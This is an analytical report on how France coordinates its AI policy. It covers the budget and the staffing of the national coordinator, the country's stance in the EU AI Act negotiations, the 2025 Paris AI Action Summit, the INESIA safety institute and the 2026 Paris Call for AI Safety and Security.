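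The 2026 budget is weaker evidence. According to the Sénat, the upper house, the programme that funds the Prime Minister's services included only 18 new posts, all for the general secretariat for defence and national security. But an AI secretariat staffed by redeploying existing officials would not have needed new posts.

*Déploiement de l’intelligence artificielle (IA) au sein du pôle ministériel* (2026), a report by the ecology ministries' inspectorate, IGEDD, proposed an AI coordinator attached to those ministries' secretary-general. This official would fit well into the Court's network but could equally work with the existing national coordinator.

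*Le déploiement de l’intelligence artificielle dans les administrations publiques* (Letier, Mercier and colleagues, 2026), a review of the whole of public administration by the finance, interior and social affairs inspectorates, found that each department was experimenting with whatever money and skills it had, without coordination or real sharing. DINUM had counted more than 140 AI products, and the number of projects per ministry ranged from none to 74. Ministries were separately building similar general-purpose assistants. From 2023 to 2025, DINUM committed 8.7 million euros to AI, the ministries 26.2 million, and the public employment service, France Travail, 18.7 million. Up to 40 percent of public employees may be using AI tools without approval, although this estimate comes from a survey of local authorities.

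This strongly supports the Court's diagnosis, but Letier and colleagues do not propose a general secretariat for AI. They address all 13 of their proposals to existing bodies. DINUM, for example, would plan shared computing infrastructure with the social security directorate, and the state's purchasing directorate would help provide common tools for support staff. Because they cover only the state's own use of AI, they are not rejecting a secretariat, but their proposals do suggest that the state could pool tools and infrastructure without waiting for one. ARIANE, the planned successor to DINUM, would strengthen the centre in this same area while leaving research and industrial policy to others.

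Like the Court, Michallet and Garnier start from the view that AI is a basic component of all public policies, but they focus more on how help reaches businesses. They argue that adequately funded chambers of commerce would be better placed than the present system to support small firms. A secretariat in Paris would not by itself provide the chambers' local network.

### Money for the third phase

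The Prime Minister can already bring ministers together on AI without a secretariat. The government launched the third phase of its AI strategy at a meeting of the Comité interministériel de l'Intelligence artificielle on 6 February 2025. In the foreword to the committee's press kit, *Faire de la France une puissance de l'IA* (2025), the Prime Minister cited the sudden rise of the Chinese company DeepSeek and called for Europe to wake up strategically. But a committee that meets occasionally cannot follow up its own decisions, which is the best practical argument for giving it permanent staff.

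The new phase's funding was modest at first. The Court priced several measures:

| Measure | Million euros | Already planned elsewhere? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ambitious AI projects in strategic sectors ("Pionniers de l'IA") | 100 | No |
| French cloud services suited to AI | 100 | Yes, in the cloud strategy |
| Computing capacity | 70 | Yes, in the cloud strategy |
| University chairs | 40 | Yes, carried over from the second phase |
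| Chips and connecting software | 25 | No |

So 210 million of these 335 million euros were not new. The Court considered the funding announced for the third phase far below the sums committed in earlier phases, even though it thought the stakes had risen.

Valentin wrote in July 2026 that the government had announced in June another 655 million euros through France 2030. This would partly answer the criticism, although it is less than two-thirds of the second phase's budget. The figure has no independent confirmation, and it is unclear how much of the money is new.

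The government also planned to give all public employees a single "sovereign" conversational assistant by the end of 2026. Valentin asked where it would be hosted and whether the host would be certified under SecNumCloud, the French security standard for cloud services. The government had not disclosed the hosting arrangements, six years after the same question first delayed the Health Data Hub.

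## Who decided France's line on safety, regulation and the Paris summit

The President and his ministers made the main decisions on AI safety, European regulation and the Paris summit. The coordinator could propose how to spend France 2030's money but had at most an advisory role in these other areas. The exception was the Global Partnership on AI, where one coordinator represented France at a high level.

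### The Global Partnership on AI

France and Canada launched the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) in June 2020 with thirteen other founding members. It brings governments and independent experts together to study how to use AI responsibly, but it cannot bind its members. Inria runs its French centre of expertise.

Renaud Vedel co-chaired the steering committee. His official GPAI profile, *Renaud Vedel*, describes a career spent mostly in the interior ministry and the police, with a period advising the Prime Minister on home affairs, security and intelligence. He therefore came to the job with contacts at the centre of government that another coordinator in the same two-person office might not have had. But he was carrying out a policy others had chosen, since Macron and the Canadian prime minister, Justin Trudeau, had been promoting the idea since 2018.

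In 2023, after Vedel had left, France proposed that GPAI work with the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. The Court of Accounts calls the result one of the main forums for governing AI internationally. That seems to overstate its importance, because the commitments that mattered most to AI companies came from the European Union and the AI summits. Guillaume Avrin was coordinator by then, but it is unconfirmed whether he had a part in the proposal.

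### The AI Act negotiations of 2023

The European Union's AI Act began in 2021 as a proposal to regulate uses of AI. A system that sorted job applications, for example, would face stricter rules than a spam filter. After ChatGPT appeared, the European Parliament also wanted rules for foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other companies build their products. In November 2023, a few weeks before the final negotiations, France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper opposing such rules. They argued that the risks lay in how people applied the technology, so the law should regulate applications rather than models.

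| Issue | What the three governments asked for | What the final law says |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Form of the rules | Codes of conduct, compulsory for all developers | Legal duties, with codes of practice as one way to show compliance |
| Information about models | "Model cards" describing capabilities and limits | Technical documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of the training data |
| Most powerful models | No separate set of legal duties | Extra testing, security and incident reporting, normally above 10²⁵ training operations |
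| Penalties | None at first | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher |

The French motive was largely industrial. Mistral, a Paris company founded that spring by former Google DeepMind and Meta researchers, was one of Europe's few serious developers of large models, and Germany had Aleph Alpha. Detailed duties would be a heavier burden for such companies than for Google or Microsoft, and nobody knew which tests would still make sense two years later. But a company that builds a medical or recruitment tool on someone else's model usually cannot inspect that model or correct its faults. Regulating only the application would have left that company responsible for problems it could not fix, which was the better argument for putting some duties on the model's developer.

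Ministers presented the French position. Bruno Le Maire, the economy minister, discussed it with his German and Italian counterparts in Rome on 30 October, and Jean-Noël Barrot held the digital portfolio. Instructions to French negotiators in Brussels go through the General Secretariat for European Affairs, which already answers to the Prime Minister. France therefore had the kind of central office on this subject that the Court wanted for AI as a whole, but industrial concerns still prevailed.

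Mistral also had an advocate in Cédric O, secretary of state for digital affairs until 2022, who had become an adviser to the company and a shareholder in it. He warned publicly about the harm that strict rules could do. It is hard to establish how much he influenced the government, because ministers had their own reasons to protect a French AI company. The coordinator's job included giving opinions on the draft law, and his department, the DGE, was the natural place for the technical work. It is unconfirmed what Avrin advised or whether it changed anything. Vedel, who had gone to run Barrot's office, may have had more influence on the subject there than he would have had as coordinator.

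The negotiators reached a deal on 9 December. Two days later, in Toulouse, Macron criticised it for regulating foundation models more strictly than Europe's competitors did. France nevertheless joined the other member states in approving the text in February 2024.

France lost on its main demand, that developers should face no detailed legal duties. It did better on open models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and reuse. The law exempts their developers from much of the required documentation, unless the model is powerful enough to count as a systemic risk. This suited Mistral, which had built its reputation on open models, although other governments and many researchers had also wanted the exemption. Later the same month, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft and a new flagship model that was not open. This damaged the argument that light rules would protect an independent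 and open European alternative, even if Mistral needed the computing power and the customers.

By 2025 opinion in Brussels had moved towards the French position. The Court reports that the Commission and the member states wanted to simplify the rules, partly because AI companies were still wary of the Act. It also credits France with some influence on the Commission's turn towards investment that year, when the Commission announced plans to mobilise 200 billion euros for AI. But the evidence for this influence is thin, and the Commission may have been responding to the European auditors' criticism of it in 2024.

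The government did not control all of French regulation. The independent CNIL drew up its own AI plan in 2023 and advised companies on how to train models without breaking data protection law. In December 2024 it and its European counterparts agreed that a company can sometimes train a model on people's personal data without their consent if it has a "legitimate interest". They also agreed that such a model is not automatically anonymous, and that training it unlawfully can make its later use unlawful. Many developers have to deal with these questions before anything in the AI Act.

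France and Germany continued to cooperate after the negotiations, mostly in research and industry. Their research ministries chose to work more closely on computing power, attracting and training talent, and the link between research and innovation. In 2025 the two countries held an industry dialogue in January and shared a stand at VivaTech in June, and a joint council of ministers included AI measures in an economic programme at the end of August. France works with a wider group of partners on European languages through ALT-EDIC, an alliance it initiated in February 2024 that has 25 member states and 88 million euros. The alliance has begun talks between owners of cultural data and developers who want to train models on that data lawfully.

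### How France ran the Paris summit

The AI Action Summit of 10 and 11 February 2025 was above all the President's project. France chaired it jointly with India, and Macron appointed Anne Bouverot, who had co-chaired the AI Commission, as his special envoy to prepare it. Each of the five themes also had its own envoy, and the coordinator led none of them. Guillaume Poupard, a former head of the national cybersecurity agency, led trustworthy AI, and Henri Verdier, then ambassador for digital affairs, led global governance. The other themes were AI in the public interest, the future of work, and innovation and culture.

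The coordination's documented role is small and indirect. In *Découvrez les résultats des 35 défis « Convergence IA »*, a press release of 10 February, France 2030 (2025) announced results from 35 projects that applied AI to social problems. The coordinator only contributes to Convergence IA, and Bruno Bonnell, head of the SGPI, presented the projects. The projects had started only in November, so visitors probably saw demonstrations more than results.

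The security services had a clearer task. ANSSI, the national cybersecurity agency, held a crisis exercise around the summit in which AI and cybersecurity experts responded to an attack on an AI system. Participants used it to spread good practice and explore how organisations could share information about serious incidents. According to ANSSI (2025), the exercise drew on a risk analysis that the CNIL, Inria and the armed forces ministry's AI agency had contributed to and 19 countries had signed.

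More than 100 countries sent representatives to the summit. On the day, 58 countries, including China and India, signed the main declaration on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, according to The Brussels Times' *58 countries, excluding the United States, agree on open, ethical AI* (2025). The European Union and the African Union Commission also signed. The Court later gave a figure of about sixty. Smaller groups adopted separate texts on work, AI in the public interest and human control of weapons. France also started a coalition on AI and the environment with two United Nations agencies. It attracted about a hundred organisations and the support of some twenty countries and international bodies.

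Current AI, a foundation that supports AI in the public interest, including better access to data and open tools, may be the most lasting new institution. It started with pledges of $400 million from governments, philanthropies and companies, and hoped to raise $2.5 billion over five years.

On the eve of the summit, Macron announced a much larger sum: 109 billion euros of investment in French AI over the following years, mainly for data centres. The United Arab Emirates alone accounted for 30 to 50 billion of it. The total was about a hundred times the second-phase budget of the national AI strategy, but it was separate from that budget and consisted mostly of promises from private investors. A two-person office would have had little to offer such investors, who needed land, a connection to the electricity grid and a sign that the President wanted them.

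### Whether the summit neglected severe risks

The first two AI summits, at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023 and in Seoul in 2024, concentrated on the dangers of the most advanced models. The Paris organisers thought this too narrow and believed governments also had to discuss who would have access to AI, what it would do to jobs, how much energy it would use and whether it would serve the public interest. RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, a commentary from a British defence think tank, compares the French ambition to the United Nations climate conferences. It also calls the summit a successful fundraiser and a chance for Macron to present a "third way" between the United States and China.

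Critics complained that Paris had dropped an existing task, not necessarily that it had added new subjects. Governments and companies had agreed in Seoul that the next summit would define red lines, the levels of risk that would require international action. Paris "went the other way", according to a TVC News report. Anthropic called the summit a "missed opportunity". According to an opinion article in the Deccan Herald, the declaration replaced specific promises to test models with hazy goals such as making AI trustworthy.

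Britain and the United States both declined to sign the summit agreement, but they disagreed with each other. Britain wanted more on national security and more practical clarity about global governance. The American vice-president, JD Vance, warned the summit against excessive regulation, according to ITPro's *UK and US reject Paris AI summit agreement*. Britain's complaint was close to that of the safety researchers, though it also had diplomatic reasons not to sign an agreement that the United States had refused.

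The texts support both descriptions. The summit widened the agenda, and its texts on work, energy and weapons dealt with real problems. The declaration also praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits and said AI should be safe and secure. But it set no threshold for dangerous capabilities and created no procedure for agreeing on one. The wider agenda does not explain this omission, because a summit with more than 100 countries could have kept a smaller group working on a threshold.

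### INESIA

France had created its own institute for AI safety just before the summit. Inria's *On the importance of a national AI strategy*, an interview with two of its staff, dates the launch of INESIA to 31 January 2025. The institute has no legal personality. Four existing bodies work together under its name:

- ANSSI contributes expertise in cybersecurity.
- Inria does research on AI and its evaluation.
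- The national metrology and testing laboratory (LNE), where Avrin had worked before becoming coordinator, tests AI systems.
- PEReN, a state centre of expertise on digital regulation, analyses how platforms and algorithms behave.

The DGE steers INESIA jointly with the General Secretariat for Defence and National Security (SGDSN), which answers to the Prime Minister and also prepares the President's defence councils. INESIA's four members already existed, which avoided a long search for staff and buildings, and Inria had been working with the other three for over a year. But the members keep their own managers and priorities, so INESIA depends on their cooperation, much as the coordinator depends on the ministries.

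According to the Court, France was the only EU country in the international network of AI safety institutes and the only one setting up such an institute. In the foreword to the press kit of the *Comité interministériel de l'Intelligence artificielle*, the Prime Minister called the French institute a first in Europe, which is true only of the European Union, since Britain had set one up in 2023.

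Funding lagged behind the launch. The second phase set aside 36 million euros for evaluating models and making them safe, but by 30 June 2025 the state had not committed any of it or chosen a body to distribute it. INESIA was not necessarily inactive, since its members could still use their ordinary budgets. For comparison, Britain gave the team that became its own institute an initial 100 million pounds.

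In September 2026 Inria announced a 13.5 million euro research programme, funded by France 2030, on evaluating the safety and reliability of AI systems, according to LaLIST's *Lancement du programme Évaluation de l'IA* (2026). The money may come out of the 36 million, of which it would be a little over a third, but this is unconfirmed. INESIA's total budget and staff in late 2026 are also unconfirmed. On 7 December, 22 months after its launch, the institute released its first publications. Boursorama's *La France avance ses pions dans la sécurité de l'IA* (2026) presented the release as part of an attempt to gain influence in safety, given that France is far behind the United States and China in building models.

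The coordination's role in evaluation is clearer in a smaller project, a public ranking of language models by how well they handle French language and culture. Inria led the development, and the ranking appeared online under the coordination's name.

### Who does what now

French policy on severe risks is increasingly a matter for the security services. In 2025 the Court listed the harmful uses of AI as disinformation, fraud, cyberattacks and the design of new nuclear, radiological, biological or chemical weapons. These all involve people misusing AI, and the Court did not list the possibility that humans might lose control of an AI system, which worries many safety researchers. On 14 October 2026 Macron devoted a whole defence council to AI. Loupia (2026), in *Emmanuel Macron place l'IA au rang du nucléaire et de l'espace*, interpreted this as putting AI on a level with nuclear weapons and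 space.

Regulation has stayed mostly with the economy ministry. Under a government plan published in September 2025, the consumer protection directorate would coordinate enforcement of the AI Act among the French regulators. The DGE would support it and represent France on the European AI Board, where member states advise the Commission and try to apply the law consistently. ANSSI and PEReN would provide the regulators with technical expertise. The plan needed legislation, and it is unconfirmed whether Parliament had passed it by December 2026. The coordinator would be an obvious choice to represent the DGE on the Board, but it is also unconfirmed whether the coordinator does so. In its opinion on the 2026 budget, the Sénat warned that limited resources could hold back the CNIL and Arcom, the media regulator. The Commission, rather than these regulators, supervises general-purpose models,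 including the most powerful ones.

The President returned to safety on 9 November 2026 with the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which he launched at a meeting at the Élysée. Some 50 people took part, including the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic and the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. The text, Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), takes up the Seoul commitments again and asks for a common framework for evaluating the most advanced models and managing their risks. It is a very different document from the declaration of 2025:

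| | Declaration of February 2025 | Paris Call of November 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Countries | About 60 | France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain |
| Companies | None | Ten, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral |
| Main subjects | Access, openness, work, sustainability and governance | Evaluation, incident alerts and developers' responsibility |
| Notable absences | United States, United Kingdom | United States, China, Google and Meta |

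The Call also promises ways to shut models down, which suggests that French policy now takes loss of control more seriously than it did in 2025. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports, however, that the companies promise outside testing but have not agreed on shared risk limits. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the Call was too weak. The countries with the most influence over advanced AI did not sign, and neither did Germany, France's priority partner, or India, which co-chaired the 2025 summit with France.

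A new coordinator had been in office for eight months by then. Whether the coordinator helped draft the Call or took part in the meeting is unconfirmed. Intelligence Online's *Raout élyséen sur la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026) reported before the meeting that Macron himself had invited the researchers and industrialists.

The President can call such a meeting within weeks, but imposing obligations on French companies requires legislation. A month before the Call, as Loupia pointed out, companies' security obligations depended on a cybersecurity bill that the Assemblée nationale had still not debated in full session nearly two years after the European deadline.
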